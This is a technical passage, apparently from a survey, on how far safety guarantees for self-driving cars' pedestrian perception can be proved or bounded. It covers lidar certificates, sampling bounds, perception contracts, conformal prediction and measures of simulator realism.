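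The checks also cover less of the lane close to the car. The laser lines spread out from the scanner and have to span the whole lane only at the stopping distance. If the lane is 3.6 metres wide and the stopping distance is 96 metres, they need to cover only the middle 75 centimetres of the lane at 20 metres. The monitor still catches a stationary obstacle when it first comes within the stopping distance. But if somebody steps into the lane 20 metres ahead, the monitor can still accept a certificate until she is near the middle.

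### How small a person can be

The guarantee covers pedestrians only if they exceed the size limits. Richmond (2020), *“Certified Control” Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, a thesis on the same system, describes a setting that rules out obstacles at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres. At 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour, the same setting rules out only obstacles at least 90 centimetres wide. Richmond notes that this would show that no car is present, but would not rule out a motorcycle.

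It would not show that no pedestrian is present either. The limit grows in proportion to distance, so a person 50 centimetres wide exceeds it only within about 53 metres. Engineers can require denser points, but this makes the certificate larger and slower to check.

They can't do the same vertically, because the scanner fixes the spacing of its rows. The one on the test car has 16 rows, two degrees apart, which leaves gaps of about 1.85 metres at a distance of 53 metres. That is taller than most people. Somebody lying in the road, 25 centimetres high, is certain to cross a row only within about 7 metres of the scanner. Scanners with more rows do better. The condition $R \subseteq O$ thus becomes a question about the smallest person the car might meet and how far away it must detect them, which engineers can answer by measuring.

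### Tests on a model car and in a simulator

Jackson and colleagues tested the monitor on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, dropping paper confetti in front of it to imitate snow. The controller filtered out the confetti readings, and the remaining points were dense enough for the monitor to accept. They then altered the controller so that it also filtered out plastic cables, which represented fallen branches. The monitor detected the resulting hole in the points and rejected the certificate.

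The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller, so there is far less to verify. The experiments show that the monitor can tolerate light "snow" and catch a filtering mistake, but they don't measure how often it would brake needlessly on a real road.

In *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars* (2021), Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues extended the certificate and tested it in the CARLA simulator. The controller now groups the points into objects and gives each object a velocity. The monitor checks that the points in each group are close together and move alike, and that the object is outside the stopping distance for its speed. In the four test scenarios, the car followed another car, approached a stationary one, approached two vehicles too close together for the controller to tell apart, and encountered a bicycle crossing the road, as in Tempe. In the last scenario,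 the monitor detected that the bicycle was too close, which would have triggered emergency braking.

These demonstrations do not estimate reliability. Wang's *Testing certified control for LIDAR and vision perception* (2020) likewise reports success in simple scenarios and leaves complex ones to later work. The CARLA tests also relied on an input model for the laser readings, and Guajardo and colleagues acknowledge that their checks ignore sensor noise and missing points. The density check can also fail unnecessarily when a surface is nearly edge-on to the scanner.

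The certificate can't rule out objects of certain shapes. A tall, thin pole or a sloping bar can fit between the points, and a horizontal parking barrier can fit between two rows. In a white-out, too few pulses get past the snow, so the monitor rejects every certificate. The monitor also can't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size.

### The assumption about laser light

A physical assumption replaces the concept "pedestrian". In the original certificate, the assumption is that a laser pulse that hits a person never returns from something further away, whether by passing through her or bouncing off her. This is very plausible for bodies and clothing, but not for glass or mirrors. If a black coat absorbs the pulse, the missing reading leaves a hole in the certificate and the car brakes.

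On an open road, however, many pulses also fail to return because they hit nothing. If every missing reading counted as a hole, the car would brake when nothing was ahead. Guajardo and colleagues therefore represent the sky, and anything beyond the scanner's range, as points at infinite distance. But a pulse absorbed by a black coat produces the same missing reading as one sent into the sky, so this version needs the stronger assumption that every person within range reflects enough laser light for the scanner to detect.

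Bansal and colleagues make nearly the same assumption explicitly, for all solid obstacles. They list fog, rain, dust and smoke as conditions that break it, along with extremely absorbent, reflective or transparent surfaces. They studied an existing algorithm that separates obstacles from the ground by looking for abrupt changes in slope between neighbouring laser points. A beam pointing down at an angle $\xi$ from a scanner at height $H_L$ hits an upright obstacle at distance $D$ at the height

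$$H(D) = H_L - D\tan\xi$$

From a scanner 2.18 metres above the road, a beam pointing 2 degrees down hits an obstacle 50 metres away at a height of 44 centimetres. If two beams hit the obstacle, the slope between the two points is vertical, so the algorithm always detects it. With the beam angles of a real scanner, the minimum height that guarantees detection is below half a metre at every distance up to 75 metres. The obstacle must also be wide enough for a beam to hit it, about 17 centimetres at 75 metres, and at least one laser point must fall on the ground in front of it.

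They tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, recorded by self-driving cars. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, an automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The group inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed none. In 153 cases the labelled box was larger than the obstacle or offset from it, and in ten the algorithm had split a vehicle in two.

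This is good evidence that the geometry works when the assumption holds, but weaker evidence for the assumption itself. The group chose clear weather, and annotators had drawn the boxes in the same kind of laser data, so a person who returned no light might have been neither detected nor labeled.

### Is it enough to be sound?

Nora Ammann defends over-approximation more generally in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Guaranteed Safe AI is the proposal that Hatfield-Dodds criticised. Ammann argues that the proposal's world model has to be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true, but doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model that predicts a temperature below 50 can be right without predicting the exact temperature.

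Ammann's more ambitious example is a check that a virus can't infect people. The check would determine whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell, without simulating a human body. If none could, the virus would be harmless. Ammann accepts that the check would rule out some helpful gene therapies.

Ammann proposes a runtime monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a more cautious controller if they disagree. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber of the bat. Nobody has proved a limit on the error from this approximation, but a monitor could detect when the real ball behaves differently from the simulated one. Seshia and colleagues likewise recommend that designers look for assumptions that are sufficient for safety and that the car can check efficiently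 while driving.

Hatfield-Dodds replied in a comment that it is "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations are feasible without being vacuous (too broad to be useful). Hatfield-Dodds also called runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

The point about monitoring seems too strong, because a guarantee can depend on an assumption that the monitor checks. For example, a car could count missing laser readings and slow down when fog makes them too frequent. Monitoring is less helpful if nobody knows how to measure whether the assumption holds. To protect a proof about generated camera images, a monitor would have to detect that an image shows a kind of pedestrian the generator can't produce.

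The charge of vacuity is harder to answer. The laser certificate is a partial counterexample because it rules out large obstacles using physics that hardly anyone disputes. But Ammann also says that the approach suits well-understood domains and is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. By that standard, it should work better for modelling a pedestrian's body than her decisions.

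Other critics of Guaranteed Safe AI argue that conservatism gains little because predicting well is most of the difficulty. For instance, a model that can't tell safe software from dangerous software would block all software. Defenders answer that the model only has to predict the quantities in the safety requirement. For a car, these include where people will be in the next few seconds.

Bansal and colleagues count an obstacle as a risk if it and the car could be in the same place within the time the car needs to stop. If the car can't reliably measure an obstacle's speed, they say, it must assume a high one. At 3 metres per second, a person standing one metre from the car's path could reach it in a third of a second. The car in the braking proofs could stop in that time only from 9.5 km/h or less, so it would have to drive that slowly past everyone waiting at a kerb. To go faster, it has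 to predict that they will probably stay where they are, which is no longer an over-approximation of what they could do.

### Braking for plastic bags

Harmless objects cause a similar problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor brakes for a harmless object once every 100 kilometres, and for a person the main perception system has missed once every million kilometres. It then makes 10,000 needless stops for each person saved. If one needless stop in 1,000 leads to a rear-end collision, it also causes ten collisions for each person saved. Most would be less serious than hitting a pedestrian, but somebody who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would also experience 150 needless emergency stops annually.

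A filter that recognised 99% of the harmless objects would reduce this to 100 needless stops and 0.1 collisions per person saved. But it would have to distinguish a plastic bag from a crouching child, and the guarantee would fail if it ever mistook the child for a bag. Proving that it never makes this mistake requires the definition that the monitor was meant to avoid. The algorithm that Bansal and colleagues studied in *Perception Simplex* (2022) faces the same trade-off. The paper reports that the proved model of what the algorithm detects leaves out the features that reduce false alarms.

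Jackson and colleagues describe a tradeoff for a simple monitor in snow. If it brakes only when 10% of the laser points are too close, it can miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer, but if it treats every close reading as an obstacle, it brakes for snowflakes. The certificate improves on this by letting the controller look for gaps between the flakes, but that doesn't help when the harmless object is a solid bag.

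### Residual assurance

When the monitor in Certified Control accepts a certificate, it establishes that no solid object above the size limits is in the part of the lane covered by the laser lines, up to the stopping distance. This rules out wheelchair users, people in floor-length coats and any other pedestrians there, even ones nobody anticipated. It assumes, without proof, that the scanner measures correctly, that everyone in the road exceeds the (corrected) size limits, and that laser light doesn't pass through people or reach the scanner indirectly. If missing readings are treated as open sky, it also assumes that every person reflects enough light for the scanner to detect.

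The certificate does not prove that a camera network recognises pedestrians, so a car that must give way to someone waiting at a crossing still depends on an unproved perception system.

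## Probabilistic and conditional guarantees

Engineers who need a perception system that recognises people can settle for either of two weaker claims. They can put a limit on how often the input model leaves somebody out, or prove that the car is safe as long as its perception errors stay within stated bounds.

### Three divided by n

Suppose engineers collect $n$ real images of pedestrians, drawn independently from the car's operating conditions, and find that the input model covers every one. "Covers" means here that some generated image lies within the allowed distance $\delta$ of the real image and has the same label. Let $p$ be the unknown share of real pedestrian images that the model does not cover. The chance that a random sample contains none of them is

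$$(1-p)^n$$

At 95% confidence, engineers can rule out every $p$ for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value they can't rule out solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 images, $p$ is at most about 0.1%. If the car later meets a million pedestrians, up to about 1,000 of these encounters could lie outside the model. The true number may be zero, but 3,000 images can't show that. To lower the limit to one encounter in a million, engineers would need three million images, all covered by the model.

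If one of the 3,000 images is uncovered, the limit rises to about 4.7/$n$, or 1,600 encounters in a million. Engineers will probably want to add the missing kind of pedestrian to the model. If they do, they need a new sample, because they will have fitted the model to the old one.

The table shows what a clean sample of 3,000 reveals about a group of people whom the model omits entirely.

| Group's share of pedestrians | Chance that the sample misses the group | Members among a million later encounters |
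|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | practically zero | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10 |

Engineers can get a stronger guarantee for a particular group by sampling it separately, but somebody has to think of the group first. If the model covers 3,000 randomly chosen images of wheelchair users, the 0.1% limit applies to wheelchair users.

### Adding the failures on covered images

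The network can also fail on images that the model covers. If $q$ is the failure rate on covered images, then

$$P(\text{failure}) \le p + q$$

A verifier can show that $q$ is zero by proving that the network stays correct within $\delta$ of every generated image. The joined-network proofs about taxiing and braking don't do this, since they cover only the exact images the generator can produce. Without such a proof, engineers have to estimate $q$ by testing. If the network gets all 3,000 covered images right, $q$ is also at most 0.1%. The total is then at most 0.2%, but the confidence drops to 90%, because each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong.

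The second test doesn't need an input model or a simulator. If a network finds the pedestrian in all 3,000 images, its failure rate is at most 0.1% at 95% confidence. For a single network, using the input model gives a weaker bound.

The indirect method becomes more useful when engineers have many networks. A direct test is valid only if nobody used the images to train or select the network, so engineers who retrain a network on its mistakes need new images. To make a claim about 20 networks at once with 95% confidence, they also have to allow for 20 chances of being misled, which doubles the limit to about 6/$n$. The limit on $p$, by contrast, holds for all 20 networks at once, even ones trained on the sample, if a verifier can prove each one correct within $\delta$.

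### What the limit assumes

The sample has to come from the conditions in which the car will drive. Images from one city in dry daylight support a limit only for that city in dry daylight. The images in the sample also have to be independent. At 20 frames per second, 3,000 consecutive frames cover two and a half minutes and might show a dozen people. If $n$ is effectively 12, the limit is 22%.

The engineers also need a reliable judge to decide whether each image has a close match with the right label. If the judge wrongly accepts half of the uncovered images, the limit doubles. But the mistakes probably won't be spread evenly across groups of images. A judge that relies on image features, as most coverage scores do, might wrongly accept every member of a group, and then the sample places no limit on that group. The sample also omits any pedestrians that annotators overlook in the recordings,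 such as a person in black at night.

Finally, the guarantee holds only if nothing relevant changes after the sample is taken. A new camera, the first snow or a new kind of electric scooter changes which images the car receives, and a guarantee based on the old sample doesn't cover the new images.

### Sampled starts, proved surroundings

A proof can replace part of the sampling. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Xinhang Ma and colleagues, AAAI 2026) samples the vehicle's starting state but uses a proof for everything that affects how the scene looks.

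For each sampled start, a verifier computes all the states that the vehicle could reach in $K$ steps, whatever values the generator's latent variables take at each step. The start passes if all these states are safe. If $V$ of $N$ starts pass, then with confidence $1-\alpha$,

$$P(\text{safe for } K \text{ steps}) \ \ge\ \frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2N}}$$

where the probability is over starts drawn in the same way. The group used 2,000 starts and 95% confidence, so the square root is about 0.03. Even if every start passes, the formula guarantees only 97%. The 3/$n$ rule would give 99.85% in that case, because it is designed for a sample without failures, whereas this formula works for any number of them.

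To carry the result over to the real camera, the group assumes that

$$\sup_{s,\omega}\ \inf_{z}\ \lVert h(s,\omega) - g(s,z)\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Here $h(s,\omega)$ is the real image in state $s$ and surroundings $\omega$. The formula means that the generator can come within $\varepsilon$ of every real image while showing the same state, which nobody can prove for pedestrians.

The group applied the method to four tasks:

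| Task | Where the images come from | Image size | What counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | X-Plane 11 | 8×16 | within 12.5 m of the centreline |
| Lane following | CARLA | 8×16 | within 1 m of the lane centre |
| Lane following, one-tenth-scale car | camera in a miniature city | 8×16 | within 1 m of the lane centre |
| Drone flight near an obstacle | AirSim | 64×64 | height 0.2–15 m, roll and pitch up to 69° |

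The generators for the three simulated tasks were each trained on about 20,000 images. For the miniature city, the only task with a real camera, the group adapted the CARLA generator with 400 hand-labelled photographs. The safety limits are generous, and those listed for the drone do not include hitting the obstacle.

The group also trained the controllers to be easier to verify, by penalising them when the range of reachable states grew quickly and by training them more on difficult starting states. The paper reports the guaranteed probabilities only as curves. They are higher than for controllers trained with three other methods. One of these methods could not train a drone controller because it is designed to verify the controller for every possible image.

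Ma and colleagues tested their assumption about the generator by searching for the latent values that best reproduce each image in a separate test set. The average error fell as they raised the number of latent variables from 2 to 64. But the assumption is about the worst image, whose error an average can hide. If 999 images have an error of 0.001 and one has an error of 0.5, the average is only 0.0015. The paper also gives no value for $\varepsilon$. The 95% confidence covers only the choice of starting states, not the possibility that the generator leaves something out.

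### Comparing movements instead of images

In *Deterministic World Model for Closed-loop Verification of End-to-End Vision-based Controller*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how far the vehicle's path with a generator departs from its path with the real camera, which avoids measuring the distance between images. Their generator has no latent variables and draws one grey image per state.

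They start both systems from the same random state, run them for $T$ steps, and record the largest difference between the real state $s_t$ and the modelled state $\hat s_t$:

$$e = \max_{0 \le t \le T} \lVert s_t - \hat s_t \rVert_1$$

where the double bars add up the differences in all the coordinates. After $k$ such pairs of runs, they sort the values and take the one in position $\lceil (k+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the limit $\Delta$. A new run from the same distribution stays within $\Delta$ of the model with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. This technique is known as conformal prediction.

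Conformal prediction works because a new run is as likely as any of the old ones to have the largest deviation. With 19 old runs, the probability that the new one exceeds them all is at most 1 in 20, so the largest of the 19 deviations is a 95% limit. For a failure probability of one in a million, engineers would need 999,999 runs, which is comparable to the number required by the 3/$n$ rule.

The verifier computes the region where the modelled vehicle can end up, and Geng and colleagues then enlarge that region by $\Delta$ on every side. If the enlarged region lies inside the target region, the real system reaches the target with at least 95% probability.

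They tried this on three standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a steep hill, and swinging a pendulum upright. They divided the starting states into thousands of cells and ran the system from 100 points in each. The last two columns show how many cells the method recognised as successful, out of those where all 100 runs succeeded.

| Exercise | $\Delta$, generator with latent variables | $\Delta$, generator without | Recognised before adding $\Delta$ | Recognised after |
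|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on cart | 1.472 | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| Car on hill | 0.054 | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.358 | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

The pole has to end up within 12 degrees of vertical. A $\Delta$ of 0.093 radians is 5.3 degrees, so the verifier has to show that the modelled pole ends up within 6.7 degrees, which it can rarely do. The margin affects the car on the hill much less, because the car only has to get 0.022 units further. In all three exercises, no test run failed from a cell that the method had approved.

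The 95% is an average over random starts, and the paper gives only one $\Delta$ for each task, so the runs that exceed it could all come from a few cells. The implementation enlarges only the region at the last of the 20 steps. That is enough to show that the pole ends upright, but not that a car avoids everybody on the way.

The "real" camera in these experiments is a renderer from the software collection OpenAI Gym. The experiments therefore show that a guarantee can carry over from a generator to the program it imitates, under the same controller. Fitting the generator to the controller's reactions reduced $\Delta$ by 9% to 24%. To use the method for pedestrians, engineers would have to drive a real car towards people or dummies many times.

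### Leaving the images out

The second way to claim less starts from the rest of the car. Let $s$ be the true state, such as the distance to a pedestrian, and $\hat s$ the network's estimate. Engineers write down a relation $M(s,\hat s)$ that says which errors are acceptable, and prove that

$$\big(\forall t:\ M(s_t,\hat s_t)\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \big(\forall t:\ s_t \text{ is safe}\big)$$

This formula contains no images, so the proof needs neither a simulator nor a generator. In their survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) call $M$ a perception contract.

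Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h towards a stationary pedestrian. It can brake at 7.93 m/s², as in the braking proofs, so it needs 12.2 metres to stop. It receives a new estimate of the distance to her 20 times a second and moves 0.7 metres between estimates. The contract allows an error of up to 2 metres, and the car brakes once the estimate is below 15 metres. At the last estimate of 15 metres or more, the pedestrian was at least 13 metres away. At the next estimate, when the car brakes, she is still at least 12.3 metres away, so the car stops in time. This completes the proof, which does not depend on what she looks like.

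The contract also has to require that the network report her at all. This is the original requirement, and it is no easier to prove than before, but because of the proof it now demands less. The network doesn't have to find her at 100 metres or in every frame. If the car brakes at 17.1 metres instead of 15, the network can miss her in three frames in a row without causing a crash.

The contract is more useful for an aircraft on a runway, because the aircraft always has a position for the network to estimate. Mitra and colleagues list applications to lane keeping, agricultural robots, automated landing and formation flight. They consider a fixed error limit too restrictive once the surroundings vary. A contract can instead permit large errors where they do no harm and only small ones near the edge of the lane. Some of the methods search for such a contract automatically. Among the contracts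 under which the vehicle is provably safe, they choose the one that best fits the network's recorded errors.

Engineers can also use contracts to find safe operating conditions. They start with a wide range of conditions and compute the contract that describes the network's errors there. If the vehicle isn't provably safe under this contract, they narrow the range and try again. One group used this procedure to find the lighting conditions and sun angles under which an automated landing system is safe.

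### Deriving the condition automatically

A related method needs no data about the network. It first assumes that the network might report anything in any state, then identifies which reports the rest of the system can't tolerate.

In a simple example, an aircraft can be on the left, in the centre or on the right of a runway. If the network outputs "left", the controller moves the aircraft one position to the right. If it outputs "right", the controller moves the aircraft one position to the left, and if it outputs "centre", the aircraft goes straight on. The aircraft leaves the runway only if it is on the left and the network outputs "right", or if it is on the right and the network outputs "left". The derived condition therefore forbids only these two of the six possible mistakes.

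In realistic systems, the condition applies to sequences of reports, because a mistake that is harmless once can be dangerous when repeated. Mitra and colleagues describe a way to derive the weakest such condition, which admits every network that would keep the system safe and no others. The test case was an aircraft that follows a centreline. Engineers can derive the condition before training a network and then use it as a requirement for training and testing.

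The developers can also turn it into a monitor that runs during operation. The monitor has no access to the true position, so they also derive conditions that depend only on the network's reports. For example, an aircraft that starts in the centre of the imaginary runway and receives the report "left" twice would move right twice and leave the runway, so the monitor can block the second move. Perception contracts are harder to use this way because checking one directly requires the true state.

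### Testing the condition

A verifier cannot prove that a network meets a perception contract, because the contract refers to the true state and the verifier has only pixels. Engineers have to test the network on recordings for which the true state is known. Such recordings are easy to get from a simulator but harder on a road, where somebody has to measure every distance with another instrument.

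The 3/$n$ rule applies again. If 3,000 independent approaches to a pedestrian contain no violation of the contract, at most 0.1% of future approaches will contain one, at 95% confidence. Engineers could get the same limit on collisions by letting the car drive itself in 3,000 approaches and seeing it stop each time. The advantage of the contract is that they can test it on recordings from a human-driven car, but a human driver takes the car into different situations than it would encounter driving itself. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) combines statistical limits on perception errors with proofs about the vehicle's motion, and avoids this problem by assuming that all recorded runs used the same controller.

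The share of images in which a network violates its contract doesn't determine the share of approaches affected. Suppose the network violates the contract in one image in 1,000. An approach that lasts ten seconds contains 200 images, so if the violations are spread out, up to a fifth of approaches contain at least one. If they are bunched together, the network could be wrong throughout one approach in 1,000 and right in all the others. A kind of pedestrian that the network never recognises would produce this pattern. According to *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, some methods that replace perception with a simplified model offer no proof that the model includes the network's real behaviour. Others offer a probability that it does, but this doesn't translate into a probability that the whole system is safe.

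The condition can also fail when the surroundings change. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to measure how likely this is. They record how often the network gives each estimate in each state and turn the counts into ranges of plausible probabilities. They then compute the lowest probability of a safe run that these ranges allow. For a new environment, they collect new recordings and calculate how likely the network's error probabilities there are to lie within the old ranges. The result is a nested claim, for example that engineers can be 90% sure that at least 99% of runs in the new environment are safe.

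Peper and colleagues report that the method reliably distinguished familiar from changed environments in two case studies, an artificial navigation task and the car on the hill. Checking for change is more honest than assuming there is none. The method still needs labelled recordings from the new environment, and those may contain no wheelchair users either.

### The open-world objection

A conditional guarantee applies only when its conditions hold. The online post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* proposes building a safe car in layers: a formally verified operating-system kernel at the bottom, sensors with measured failure rates above it, and a set of formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety at the top. The post argues that the car will not cause an accident if the sensors are right and everybody else follows the rules. This means that no pedestrian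 can do anything illegal, such as jumping out in front of the car away from a crosswalk. Depending on how one reads these conditions, the guarantee might not cover the woman in Tempe.

In a comment on the post, the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich objected that failure rates work for brakes and engines but are hard to extend to perception. A car can drive cautiously when its perception system is uncertain, but only if the system can detect its own uncertainty. Dietterich considers this problem solved for the ordinary randomness of familiar scenes, but not for unfamiliar ones. A network can detect something new only if its internal features distinguish it from everything known, and Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee that a network has such features. Predicting how people will move has the same weakness, because companies keep selling new devices to ride, and their riders move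 in new ways. Dietterich concludes that "safety in an open world cannot be proved".

The objection is convincing against proof but less so against the sampling bound. That bound puts an upper limit on how often unfamiliar pedestrians appear, and the car doesn't have to notice them because an annotator can spot them later in the recordings. But the bound assumes that nothing changes after the sample is taken. Because an open world is always changing, engineers would have to keep drawing new samples for as long as the cars are on the road. Dietterich likewise recommends monitoring after deployment, investigating near misses and updating the design, but warns that budget cuts and staff turnover often undermine this work.

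The post's author agreed with the general claim but said it doesn't affect the narrower goal of a car that causes no accidents. Another commenter replied that the driving rules assume that pedestrians follow the rules too, which real pedestrians don't. Dietterich suggested speaking of "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how much the assumptions shrink. The author liked the idea and renamed the post.

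### Residual assurance

If an input model covers every one of 3,000 randomly chosen pedestrian images, engineers can be 95% confident that it covers at least 99.9% of images drawn in the same way. If a verifier has also proved that the network is right within $\delta$ of every generated image, they can be equally confident that the network misses at most 0.1% of them. This assumes, without proof, that the sample matches the conditions on the road, that the judge recognised every uncovered image, and that nothing has changed since. The missed 0.1% could include every member of a rare group.

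The semi-probabilistic framework gives a lower bound on the probability that a vehicle stays within its limits for a fixed number of steps. With 2,000 starts, this bound is never above 97%, and it depends on the unproved assumption that the generator can closely match every real image. Geng and colleagues do not make this assumption. They show that at least 95% of runs from random starts reach the target, provided that future runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. So far, those calibration runs have come from a renderer.

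Perception contracts and derived conditions establish that the vehicle is safe on every image, real or generated, for which the network's errors stay within the limits, including images of pedestrians nobody anticipated. For a pedestrian detector, staying within the limits includes reporting the pedestrian soon enough for the car to stop. The proof assumes that the equations of motion are right, and it does not show whether the network stays within the limits on the road.

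## Comparing simulated and real sensor data

The limit of $3/n$ depends on a judge who can decide whether a generated image closely matches a real one. A direct way to decide is paired validation, in which engineers reproduce a recorded scene in simulation, with the same camera position and objects, and compare the two. Virtual KITTI 2, for example, is a simulated counterpart of the KITTI driving recordings in which a virtual camera follows the real camera's path frame by frame.

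### Which image needs a match

Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, defined several levels at which a generated image can match reality. At the level of appearance, the image $g(s)$ passes if

$$\exists x \in R(s):\ d(g(s), x) \le \varepsilon$$

where $R(s)$ is the set of all real images that fit the scene description $s$. Nobody can define this set, so Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao treat it as an oracle and replace it in practice with images that somebody has collected. The replacement errs on the safe side, since the closest collected image can't be closer than the closest real one.

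A proof needs to start from a real image and find a generated match. The definition does the reverse, so a simulator could satisfy it while omitting most pedestrians. Paired validation does start from a real recording, but it tests only one image at a time.

### Appearance

Real and synthetic images differ by far more than the pixel changes that verifiers can handle. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* by Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), even the most accurate of ten generators differed from the simulator pictures it was trained to reproduce by an average of 9% of the brightness range, or about 23 levels out of 255. Several problems in the 2026 verification contest allow a change of one level.

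Engineers therefore use similarity scores, which tolerate small shifts and changes of shade. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested 13 such scores and found that they were not consistent across driving tasks. A high score for a whole image can also hide flaws in an important part of it, such as a pedestrian. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measured similarity to real camera images on a scale where 1 means identical. Pure simulation scored 0.21, and mixed reality, which combines physical driving with virtual elements, scored 0.93. Much of the improvement probably comes from the real background, so the higher score is weak evidence of how well the set-up draws a virtual pedestrian.

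Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, came close to the best possible realism score without drawing realistic objects. They entered a competition that supplied simulated copies of two real intersections and scored entries by comparing 50 synthetic laser scans with 50 real ones. The score compares where the points lie when all the scans in each set are pooled. Chen and Kuo divided the space into small cells and gave each cell as many points as it contains on average in real scans. This raised the score for one intersection from 0.589 to 0.947, close to the 0.949 that two sets of real scans score against each other. Only about 29% of the points came from the simulated scene, and they scattered the rest at random within their cells. The points in places where people usually walk therefore need not form the shape of a person, even when their number is right.

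### Outputs

Engineers can also run the same network on a real image and its simulated counterpart and check whether it detects the same objects in both. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) did this with three object detectors, using recorded images and images rendered from a neural reconstruction of the same scene.

Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao restyled 90 KITTI photographs in three ways and ran three detectors on the originals and the copies. They count only disagreements that affect safety, and they ignore objects below a certain size. If a slow-moving car's detector finds a pedestrian 200 metres away in only one of the two images, the difference hardly matters. A disagreement is dangerous when the detector misses an object in the photograph but finds it in the copy, because this leads to what Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence. Finding the object only in the photograph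 leads to a false alarm.

Changing the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the copies by up to 20% affected the number of disagreements. For one detector and one style, the number ranged from 105 to 123. The best settings differed between detectors, so an input model tuned to one network may suit another less well, which would reduce the saving from using one model for 20 networks. The group also chose the settings on the same 90 images and left testing on separate images to later work.

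Simulated sensor data can be inaccurate and still, after further processing, produce results that closely match those from real data, as *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Evaluating a Radar Simulation for Virtual Testing* (2020) points out for radar models.

### Internal features

Engineers can also compare the intermediate values a network computes from real and simulated data, but the result depends on which layer they compare. *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Autonomous Driving* (2025) passed images from KITTI and two virtual versions of it through a standard image network. In the early layers, images with the same style clustered together. In the later layers, real and virtual images of the same scene moved closer to each other. Such comparisons also include features that have no effect on the network's output.

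### The evidence that decides the output

Suppose a network steers left in a real scene because of a pedestrian ahead, but steers left by the same angle in the simulated copy because of a road sign. The outputs agree, but the simulated test provides no evidence about how the network reacts to pedestrians. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) proposed comparing the parts of each image that determine the output. The 2026 study develops this idea and calls agreement on these parts mechanism parity.

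To find them, a search alters the image $x$ slightly until the network's output shifts by a set amount. It looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\big(q(x') - q(x) - \delta\big)^2 + w\,\operatorname{mean}|x' - x| + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x')$$

Here $q$ is a single number that summarises the output, such as the steering angle, and $\delta$ is the intended shift, either 0.1 or −0.1. The second term keeps the alteration small, and the third discourages speckled patterns. Among the altered images that achieve at least 80% of the shift, the method selects the one that differs least from the original. The size of the change at each pixel forms a map $M(x)$ of the decisive evidence. After averaging each map over a grid of 16×16 squares, the method compares the photograph $x_r$ with its synthetic counterpart $x_s$:

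$$D = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256}\big(M_p(x_r) - M_p(x_s)\big)^2$$

A small $D$ means that the network relied on similar parts of both images.

Safaei and colleagues applied this to 96 pairs from three KITTI scenes. They tested three networks without retraining them. One estimates a steering angle, one marks the drivable area and one marks lane lines. Ten diffusion generators made the synthetic images by redrawing each scene in the style of Virtual KITTI 2 from a colour-coded map of its objects. One generator learned only to reproduce the simulator's picture. The other nine also learned to match the three networks' outputs or their decisive evidence.

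If output agreement reliably indicated decisive evidence, $D$ would fall as agreement rose, and their rank correlation would be close to −1. The table shows the correlations the group found.

| Network | Main scenes | 95% interval | Two further scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.22 | 0.10 to 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.19 to 0.02 | −0.02 |

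For steering in the main scenes, pairs with more similar outputs had slightly less similar evidence. The correlation with $D$ was at most 0.22 in either direction for appearance similarity, measured by a learned score, and at most 0.20 for distance between internal features. The clearest exception was in the two additional scenes, where the correlation between another appearance score and $D$ reached −0.41 for the drivable area.

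The group also looked for images that ranked high on appearance and outputs but had very different decisive evidence. It found 426 (14.8%) in 2,880 comparisons. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected share would be 13.5%, so checking appearance and outputs did not make such cases rarer.

Two features of the set-up weaken these findings. The study scores each generated image's appearance against the simulator's picture but compares its outputs and evidence with those for the photograph, so it doesn't test whether resemblance to the photograph predicts similar evidence. The outputs also agreed poorly, averaging 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for the drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines on scales where 1 is perfect. The benchmark therefore contains few pairs with nearly identical outputs, which are the pairs engineers would be most tempted to trust.

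### A planted cue

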